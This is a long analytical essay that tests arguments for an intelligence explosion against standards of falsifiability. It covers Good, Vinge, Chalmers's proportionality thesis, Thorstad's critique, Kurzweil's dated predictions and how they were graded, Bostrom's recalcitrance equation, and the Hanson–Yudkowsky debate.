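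Good was more careful elsewhere. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, it was "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this estimate. He also thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to be good with language. Today's leading AI systems fit that description, but this is no evidence for step 4, because he based the prediction on his ideas about how brains work.

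In *The Singularity: A Reply*, David Chalmers repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of a teacher's work, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe it. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can only learn so much. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody needs evidence that designing machines is different from teaching.

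### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that an intelligence explosion would limit what we can predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Yet he gave a fixed window for its arrival, because he knew that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

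The two claims are compatible, since we can predict when a letter will arrive without knowing what is in it. We can test what Vinge said about the years before the event, but we can't test his claim that the world afterwards is unpredictable until we get there. If he is right, his own descriptions of that world deserve little trust. For example, he imagined minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, but admitted that he was relying only on analogies.

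Vinge named several signs that the singularity was coming, including machines taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner. He thought the time this took for ideas had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Vinge also described what people would see if superintelligence was not coming, which few forecasters do. Chips would become too complex for engineers to automate their design, and hardware improvements would start to level off in the early 2000s. They didn't level off then, but people could expect decades of faster chips without expecting superintelligence, so this is only weak evidence for his view.

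The period he predicted ends in about four years. If superhuman AI hasn't arrived by then, he will have been wrong about the date, but we will have learned little about whether such an AI would set off an intelligence explosion. If superhuman AI arrived in 2029, that wouldn't settle the question either.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that an opponent would have to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

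1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". For the first, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will be able to simulate, and that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve a technology soon after they invent it. He accepts that this isn't true of every way of producing intelligence. For example, having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children, and simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent.

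The third premise depends on a step missing from Good's argument, which Chalmers states explicitly and calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". For the argument to work, it is enough that people can build one type of system for which the thesis holds over, say, a hundred generations.

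Chalmers also gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence", in case no single quantity deserves the name. Take programming ability. Let G(*x*) be the programming ability of a system *x*, and let G′(*x*) be the greatest programming ability that *x* could give to a system it builds. The argument requires that people can build a better programmer than themselves, and that for any two systems *a* and *b* in the resulting line, with *a* the better programmer,

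G′(*a*) / G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*) / G(*b*)

Suppose the best system people can build is 1.1 times as good at programming as they are. That system can build one at least 1.1 times as good as itself, and the *n*th generation is at least 1.1ⁿ times as good as people. Other abilities grow with programming only if they are correlated with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

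Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which each gain is half the previous one. The table compares this with a steady 10% gain, setting human ability at 100.

| Generation | Gains of 10% each time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

The results in the first column grow without limit, while those in the second never rise more than about 21% above the human level. The two columns are identical after one generation, so a single impressive improvement doesn't favour either over the other. Researchers could tell them apart after the second generation, but only if they could measure ability to within a few per cent.

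In an intermediate case, the gains are 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of 10% and so on. Ability then has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. Critics therefore can't establish a ceiling just by showing that gains will shrink, and even if there is no ceiling, supporters still have to show that growth will be fast enough to be an explosion.

Drew McDermott, who in 1976 had complained about wishful names for programs, objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument is formally valid because his definitions require each generation to beat the last by at least a fixed amount. He is right, but McDermott's objection then applies to the premise that such generations will keep coming.

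The choice of scale matters here, as it did for the models that completed 60%, 80% and 90% of their tasks. If we take logarithms of the scores that rise by a steady 10%, the percentage gains shrink each time. Chalmers sees the problem and asks for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence well enough. But people's intuitions about how much cleverer one machine is than another are too imprecise to tell 10% from 5%.

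Chalmers defines defeaters as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives, since people may decide not to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or an AI+ may see that creating a successor isn't in its interest. He thinks motives are the most likely obstacle.

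Chalmers doesn't count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because then his conclusion would be almost trivial. Diminishing returns, for instance, would refute his argument. But he concedes in a footnote that the distinction is blurry for limited resources. Suppose that AI+ arrives and progress then slows because chip factories take years to build. A supporter could say that a defeater had kept the AI from using its abilities, while a critic could say that it never had the ability to cause an explosion. Chalmers says the blur matters little for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for testing the argument, because a shortage of some kind is one of the most likely ways for an explosion to fail.

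### Are the growth assumptions supported?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the assumption that rapid growth would then continue until they far surpassed it. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

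Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries were arguably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem decisive against the example, which leaves very little evidence for the thesis.

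Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to fool are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. Some steps may be impossible to speed up, and if a tenth of the work stays as slow as before, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Growth can also hit physical limits, such as how much heat a chip can withstand. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

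The figures for chips can also support the intelligence explosion hypothesis. Chips kept improving at the usual rate through that eighteen-fold fall in research productivity because companies put far more money and people into the research. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers, so the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the hypothesis build falling productivity into their models. The bottleneck in his example would rule out unlimited acceleration, but research at ten times today's pace would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

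Thorstad's argument from performance has a problem of scale much like Chalmers's. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in several tasks, including chess, as measured by Elo ratings. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means expected odds of about 10 to 1 at any level, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. This objection doesn't apply to some of his other examples, such as weather prediction.

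His remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so this reason will persuade only readers who already find an explosion improbable, perhaps because of his other reasons.

Thorstad shows that Chalmers has not given enough support for the growth assumptions, but not that they are false. Thorstad (2022), a working paper also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called them "implausible". In the published version, he calls them "undersupported", which is the verdict his arguments justify.

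### Is the question scientific?

A harsher criticism is that nobody can study the question scientifically. David Sumpter, an applied mathematician at Uppsala University, made this criticism in *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013), a guest post on the statistician Olle Häggström's blog. He found no logical error in the texts he had read. By "nonsense" he meant that they weren't based on observation.

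Sumpter imagines somebody in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot for the first time and predicts flying chariots that drop bombs on cities. The neighbours call this nonsense, and Sumpter thinks they are right, even though the prediction eventually comes true. Seeing one chariot is a good enough reason to try building a four-wheeled waggon, but not to forecast flying bombers. He says that scientists make models, test them against data and revise them, and that with an intelligence explosion there is nothing to test.

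Häggström (2013) answered the next day in *No nonsense*. He was agnostic about whether an explosion would happen, but argued that a claim about the distant future can be scientific if it follows from parts that people can test now. For example, climate scientists can't observe the climate of the far future, but they can test their models of the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. He admitted that research on an intelligence explosion was far less developed than climate science.

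Häggström also took Sumpter to be arguing that an intelligence explosion is improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than something like a robot that can walk in a breeze. He replied that success at a much harder task need not be much less likely. For example, he had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all sixteen attempts, so he put his chance of finishing the next one at 0.97, only slightly below the 0.995 he gave for completing its first 500 metres.

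In the comments, Sumpter said he had never called an explosion unlikely. He argued that a forecast about a runner rests on a model that people have checked on many runners, whereas he could think of many models of an explosion, with many parameters that nobody could estimate. He told Häggström to look at how much of Darwin's *Origin of Species* consists of data. They agreed to disagree, and Häggström suggested that they differed over how much deduction from limited data is acceptable when the stakes are so high.

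Sumpter's example is flawed because it compares the probability of flying chariots with that of waggons, when both could come true, and both did. He should have compared a future with flying chariots to one without them. The sight of a chariot was about equally likely in either case. With that correction, his criticism fits Good's argument well, because the computers of 1965 would have looked the same whether or not step 4 was true. Häggström was right that the question could become scientific. But the part that most needed testing was how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and in 2013 he still called that an open problem.

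The writer Freddie deBoer later made a related charge in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*. He complains that nobody has set criteria for recognising a singularity, so no prediction of one can ever turn out wrong. "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable," he writes. This is a fair criticism of people who use the word loosely, and a partly fair one of Vinge, who didn't say how to establish that a machine was superhuman.

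But a term with a vague boundary can still have clear cases. Even if we can't say exactly where AI++ begins, Chalmers's third premise would be false if AI+ existed for a century and never got much better, with no war, ban or shortage holding it back. People could also test the proportionality thesis on successive generations of machines without defining a singularity.

### The two versions under the five tests

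| Test | Good | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Partly, because the main premise is missing | Yes, even without the word "intelligence" |
| Measurement | No | No, though he says what needs measuring |
| Risky prediction | One with a date, which failed | None with a near date |
| Revision | Does not apply to a first statement | Better on content, worse on dates |
| Use | Little at first | Yes |

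Good's failed date counts against his judgement about when the machine would arrive, but not against step 4, which applies only once the machine exists. Chalmers thought the move from decades to centuries made the forecast "conservative rather than radical", but it also made the forecast much harder to refute and added no new prediction. By Lakatos's standard, that part of the revision is degenerating. The proportionality thesis is an improvement because it implies that the gains from one generation of machines to the next should not shrink, which Good never spelled out. This makes the revision theoretically progressive, though Chalmers had no confirmed prediction in 2010.

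Good's paper had little influence on academics when it appeared. Chalmers's article drew 26 responses. Seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and by his count three of those engaged with his premises in detail. Chalmers called this a partial success. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole argument might depend on it.

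## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its dated predictions

Good and Chalmers asked what would happen once machines could design better machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts instead from charts of past progress. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045, and bases both forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The law combines a measurable claim about computing power per dollar with a much broader claim about progress since the beginning of life.

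### The law and its parts

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies the law to every "evolutionary" process, a term Kurzweil uses for both the evolution of species and the history of technology. Each stage of such a process supplies tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers, so progress multiplies by a constant factor in each period. People also invest more in a technology as it gets cheaper, and Kurzweil argues that the growth rate then rises exponentially too, which he calls double-exponential growth.

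Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Progress with vacuum tubes followed an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. But engineers switched to transistors when they could no longer shrink the tubes, and he expects somebody to find a new method each time an old one stops improving.

His best evidence is about computing. He plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. By his reckoning, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second) and that $1,000 would buy as much around 2023. But for the years from 2000 onwards, he switched to counting a simpler type of calculation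 used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. By his own estimate, the switch had the same effect as about six years of progress.

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to his twentieth-century data. It predicts that computing power per dollar would slightly more than double every year from 2016 to 2026, growing about 1,700-fold in total. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grew 1.5-fold a year over the past decade, which comes to only about 58-fold. If they are right, growth has remained exponential, but its rate has fallen instead of rising as Kurzweil's formula predicted. The two estimates may not count calculations in the same way, though.

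The broader claim is much harder to check. Kurzweil wrote that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic is correct (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460), but he doesn't define a year of progress. The closest he comes is saying that evolution increases "order". Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of his essays, defines order as how well information fits a purpose, which for living things is survival. He gives no unit for order, so nobody can check whether the order of bacteria or telephones has doubled.

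Armstrong and colleagues judged the general law and the trend in computing separately, using their test of whether each would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor strikes could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have delayed industry. Anyone who thinks a law sets the pace of both has to reject much of what biologists and historians believe. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the general law, and regard it as a literary device. The trend in computing passed the test, as Moore's law did.

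In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the law applied to "all of technology", but *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) restricts it to information technologies. When some critics pointed out that razors had gone from one blade to two to four, and asked where the eight-blade ones were, he answered that shavers "are not (yet) an information technology". He restricts the law because storing or sending a bit of information takes hardly any material. But unless he says in advance which technologies count, he can explain any slow one by saying that it hasn't become an information technology yet. He did say that medicine had just become one, so his prediction of exponential progress there could fail.

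### Choosing the milestones and the axes

Kurzweil's most striking chart shows progress in general, plotting major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each happened and how long it was until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The events fall close to a straight line, with the time between them shrinking towards the present.

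Much of that line comes from how the chart is built. The gap after an event 1,000 years ago can't be longer than 1,000 years, or the next event would lie in the future. The gap could be much shorter, but only if the list included many events from around that time, and people who list milestones tend to know more about recent ones. Anyone who picked four events between a million and 100,000 years ago, four between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, and so on, would get a roughly straight line whatever had happened in history.

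In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about AI, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, he found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a chart, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past, and that anyone projecting the trend should use an ordinary time axis, as he did in his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and other inventions.

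Kevin Kelly made a more general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). An exponential curve on ordinary axes seems to shoot upwards just before the chart ends, wherever that is. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the curve looks the same everywhere but argued that its level still matters. Only a few thousand people cared when the internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but growth of the same shape from 10 million to 80 million changed the world.

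Kurzweil is right that a computer that matches a human brain matters more than one that matches an insect's, even if the curve has no bend between them. But this defence depends on the computing data, and he has conceded that the milestone chart can't be used to date anything.

The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which only looks exponential early on. In his examples, such as American oil production, growth began to have serious effects on society at around a tenth of its final level, so only about a tenfold increase remained. Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve begins when an old one flattens. Modis replies that such a series of curves follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

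According to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis compiled a list of milestones from thirteen sources, one of them his own, and concluded that change had peaked around 1990. Many of the dates are averages of several events, as Modis notes, so the length of a gap between milestones depends partly on which events he grouped together. He also calculated that if milestones had kept increasing exponentially, there would be more of them in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, which is hard to believe even for a year of rapid progress in AI.

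But his own forecasts show how easy it is to predict a ceiling too early. He thought internet use had already levelled off at 72% of the population in the United States and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. Roughly nine in ten people in both places are now online. We can't tell from the early part of a curve how high it will go, so both men need some other reason for their view, such as a physical limit or a promising new method.

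### A singularity without infinity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil considered whether knowledge could reach a singularity in the mathematical sense. If knowledge grows in proportion to the amount that already exists, it grows exponentially and stays finite, but if it grows in proportion to the square of that amount, or to any power above one, it becomes infinite at a definite date. He wrote that infinite knowledge was "hard to imagine" because matter and energy appear to be finite. He thought the data fitted a double exponential, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but also stays finite.

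He had said much the same in 2001, when he wrote that the growth rates would "remain finite". In his reply to Kelly, he explained that he had meant "singularity" to suggest the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders can't see past. Yet he believes we can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, and he has described it at length. So he uses the word without the infinity or the complete unpredictability that it suggests.

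*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 that people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. This extraordinary claim is the one his critics should examine, and proving that growth can't become infinite wouldn't refute it. His supporters still have to explain how anyone would measure such an increase. His forecast that $1,000 of computing would match all human brains combined around 2049 is easier to test.

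The general law therefore does badly on most of the five tests. Little of it can be measured once the words "order" and "progress" are removed, and its most famous chart can't be used to predict anything. Kurzweil has found the law useful for timing his own inventions, which is why he began studying trends, but he needed only the trends in computing and similar technologies for that.

### How the predictions were graded

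In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He later reviewed the predictions for 2009, which he counted as 147. He rated 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", together 86%, with another 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He complained that critics picked out his failures, and mentioned one who listed five false predictions and three accurate ones and ignored the rest.

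Stuart Armstrong's grading of the book avoids this problem. He divided the same predictions into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. Each volunteer rated at least ten statements on a five-point scale from true to false, and one rated all 172, for a total of 531 ratings. They allowed Kurzweil two extra years, so a statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report, also gives ratings from a second group of volunteers on the website Youtopia, who rated more harshly but did not work in random order.

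In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. He received 3,078 ratings from 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement.

| Year predicted | Graders | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

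The volunteers unanimously rejected five of the statements about 2019, most of them about lifelike virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

Loose wording explains much of the gap between Kurzweil's own score and the others. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this as correct because people carried music players and phones in their pockets, and his evidence included a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted cameras and music players as portable computers. These readings are possible, but the first prediction would have misled someone in 1999 who planned a business around computerised jewellery.

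The score also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half as false and the second as true, so a failed forecast earned half marks for saying that local roads would mostly stay the same. In the second round, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so one that was certain to come true would still count as a success.

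A reader of *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier post about his record, suggested a way to detect vague wording. Some graders would score the real predictions, and others would score the same predictions reversed, so that "will be ubiquitous" becomes "will not be ubiquitous". If the two scores add up to more than 100%, graders are agreeing with statements that sound true either way. This test would be worth trying on all forecasts about AI.

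Armstrong thought 42% was a good score, because many of the predictions were specific and a random guess would usually be wrong. When a reader asked how he had worked out the score to expect by chance, he said it was a subjective impression. A better comparison would be with other people's forecasts from 1999. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil is good at projecting trends in computing and bad at judging his own record. That seems right for the 2009 predictions, but the ones for 2019 did worse.

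### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil has stated the 2029 forecast in at least two ways. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* quotes him as saying that an AI will by then pass a valid Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He equates passing the test with human-level intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he has also said an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

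The version about the Turing test looks likely to come true, and with three years to go, the prediction is no longer surprising. AI systems already hold long, fluent conversations, and an expert judge might have to identify them by noticing that they know too much. The other version is far more demanding, because a machine would also have to nurse patients and rewire old houses. AI Myths objects that a machine could pass the test without human-level intelligence, and that is still a good objection. Its claim that AI systems are useless outside a single narrow task is out of date.

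A bet offers a clear way to settle the easier version. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the test by 2029, under detailed, negotiated rules. Kurzweil has said that if a machine passes in 2033 instead, he will lose the bet but his vision will still be "essentially correct". He has a point, since by his account Kapor expected the machine to be centuries away, if it came at all. A pass in 2033 would be much more probable on Kurzweil's view than on Kapor's. However, a forecaster who claims credit for a result four years late should also say how long a delay would count as a failure.

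The forecast was risky when he made it. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that even a century might well be too short for superintelligent AI and the other technologies Kurzweil expected by 2045. Kurzweil had already made one dated prediction that was a notable success. In the 1980s he predicted that a machine would beat the world's best chess player in 1998, and Fortune notes that it happened in 1997.

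Kurzweil's 2029 forecast does much better on the five tests than the law behind it. People can restate the forecast and measure it, at least in the form of the bet, and it could have been badly wrong. It has also given his critics a definite date to argue about. His willingness to stretch that date counts against him on the revision test.

If Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 comes true, it would support his date more than the law he used to explain it. He thought the most promising route to human-level AI was to copy the design of the brain, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030. He also predicted in 2001 that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and then work through the world's literature, which is closer to how today's language models learned. But he based his timetable on what $1,000 of computing could do, whereas companies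 train the leading models in data centres that cost billions.

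## Bostrom's equation and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Kurzweil's charts record how quickly people have improved computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how quickly an AI would improve once it was doing much of the work itself. He answers with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. If a laboratory puts in 100 units of effort a month and each extra unit of intelligence takes 20, intelligence rises by 5 units a month.

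Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which an AI's own actions drive most of its further improvement. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, shows that a useful tool can be far from this point. Suppose Google helps people find things online 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their total working time, and Google's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is a feedback loop too weak to notice.

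### Two cases

After the crossover, suppose that the AI does nearly all the work and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*, so that optimisation power is *cI*. If recalcitrance is a constant *R*, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*R*) × *I*

and intelligence grows exponentially. That need not be fast. At 2% a year, Thorstad points out, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

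Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals *k*/*I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*k*) × *I*²

The solution starting from *I*₀ is *I* = *I*₀ / (1 − *cI*₀*t*/*k*). Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and intelligence becomes infinite at *t* = *k*/(*cI*₀). The table compares these cases with two in which recalcitrance rises. In every row, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 1 unit a year.

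| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/*I* | 2.0 | infinite | – |
| stays constant | 1.6 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| rises as *I* | 1.5 | 2.0 | 11 |
| rises as *I*² | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

In Bostrom's own example, people also keep working on the AI, and their constant effort has been doubling its intelligence every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. At the crossover the AI contributes as much effort as the people do, and from then on its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. If we set *I* = 1 at the crossover and measure time in months, d*I*/d*t* = (ln 2/18) × *I* × (1 + *I*). The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 18. The equation would have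 to break down before then, and Bostrom's conclusion depends on it not breaking down too early.

### An equation that cannot be wrong

Grace labels the equation "true by definition", so no possible history of AI could contradict it. If a great deal of effort produces little improvement, for example, the equation implies that recalcitrance was high.

Physics has an equation of the same form. Electrical resistance is defined as voltage divided by current, so "current equals voltage divided by resistance" can't be false either. Ohm's law adds that, for many materials, resistance stays the same when the voltage changes. That claim could be false, and anyone with a voltmeter and an ammeter can check it. It fails for the filament of a light bulb, because the filament heats up. Bostrom's equation needs a similar claim about how recalcitrance behaves, and some way of measuring effort and intelligence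 separately.

A commenter on Grace's post asked how intelligence could be measured. Suppose a new computer can compute twice as many square roots in an hour as the old one, or predict the weather a few days further ahead. Is it twice as intelligent, or more intelligent by a fixed amount? The answer changes the recalcitrance, much as the choice of scale changed the gains in Chalmers's argument. If we score the machines in the exponential case by the logarithm of *I*, their recalcitrance rises exponentially instead of staying constant.

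The equation has still been useful, because it separates two claims that people often confuse. "Investors will pour money into AI once it reaches the human level" is about effort, whereas "the easy ideas have already gone" is about recalcitrance. Bostrom also judged recalcitrance separately for each route to greater intelligence. He thought it rises steeply for better diets and public health, and is already high for organisations. For simulated human brains, he thought it would probably fall after the first success, because engineers could then edit software instead of scanning tissue, but rise again later. He found AI software hard to judge, but thought that extra data and hardware might make improvement very easy. He concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years.

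Grace did not find the argument convincing. When she wrote it out as ten steps, she had to add assumptions that the chapter does not state. One is that recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, which is what a sceptic would deny.

### Do Bostrom's examples support him?

Thorstad counts five reasons in the chapter to expect low recalcitrance. He thinks two of them only restate the hope behind the intelligence explosion. One is that a single clever insight about software might produce superintelligence in one leap. The other is that AI systems might become good enough at general reasoning to use it to improve themselves. He accepts that both are possible but finds no evidence that either is likely.

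He finds the other three plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them. Engineers could no doubt improve on the first simulated brain, give an AI more to read, or run it on better hardware, but this doesn't show that the improvements would be large enough or last long enough to be an explosion. Bostrom's example of extra reading was the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that knowledge, and it "has only taken us so far". This reply is weak because no person has read more than a tiny part of the library. A commenter on Grace's post raised a better objection in 2014, asking why a human-level AI that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to the human level. This is roughly what happened. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do most human jobs, so they had already used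 up much of the easy gain from extra reading.

Bostrom called a rapid takeoff likely, and Thorstad's objection to that claim stands. The objection is weaker if, as a defender can say, Bostrom's examples were meant only to show that an explosion could happen, because by Currie's standard that needs little evidence. A restatement can also be an advance if it is more specific than the original. For example, if only one insight is missing, some project should suddenly improve without more data or hardware, which people can watch for.

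They also disagree about Moore's law, which Bostrom cites as roughly in line with his 18-month doublings. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since each doubling now takes far more research than it used to, and infers that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance by the effort per unit, not per doubling, and by that definition it has been falling. On Thorstad's figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Doubling the 1972 count adds a few thousand transistors, while doubling the 2022 count adds more than a hundred billion, so the effort per added transistor has fallen enormously.

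Thorstad argues more convincingly that doubling a machine's transistors does not double its intelligence. If it did, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He and Bostrom would need a unit of intelligence to settle the matter.

A defender of the intelligence explosion, commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, suggests arguing about the price of research rather than intelligence. The question is then whether AI makes a researcher's year of work cheaper faster than new ideas become harder to find. The commenter admits that this wouldn't prove that machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, only that they will do orders of magnitude more intellectual work, which matters about as much in practice. This version is easier to test because people already measure prices and hours.

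### The debate of 2008

Before Bostrom's book appeared, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same question on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They began in 2008, met for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in capability. He expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly at some point that it would far surpass everything else in the world within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, with output doubling every few months, but he thought many machines, companies and people would bring this about together and no single project would leave the rest behind.

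Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind. He believed that about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from the human level, and that a small team that found them might need only "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought that powerful insights were rare and that most tools become useful through thousands of small improvements. He believed that people are powerful mainly because of accumulated content, such as knowledge, techniques and institutions, and that an AI would need a great deal of it too.

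Hanson also asked why the argument for an explosion doesn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools. His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose group did not take over the world even though he had planned a set of computer tools that would help users improve the tools themselves.

Two examples from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrate the dispute over sharing. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, partly because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had produced. Our ancestors, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't import human genes. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like species. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would form their concepts separately and so, in effect, think in different languages.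 Hanson expected AI projects to be more like countries. He argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few designs, which makes improvements easier to share.

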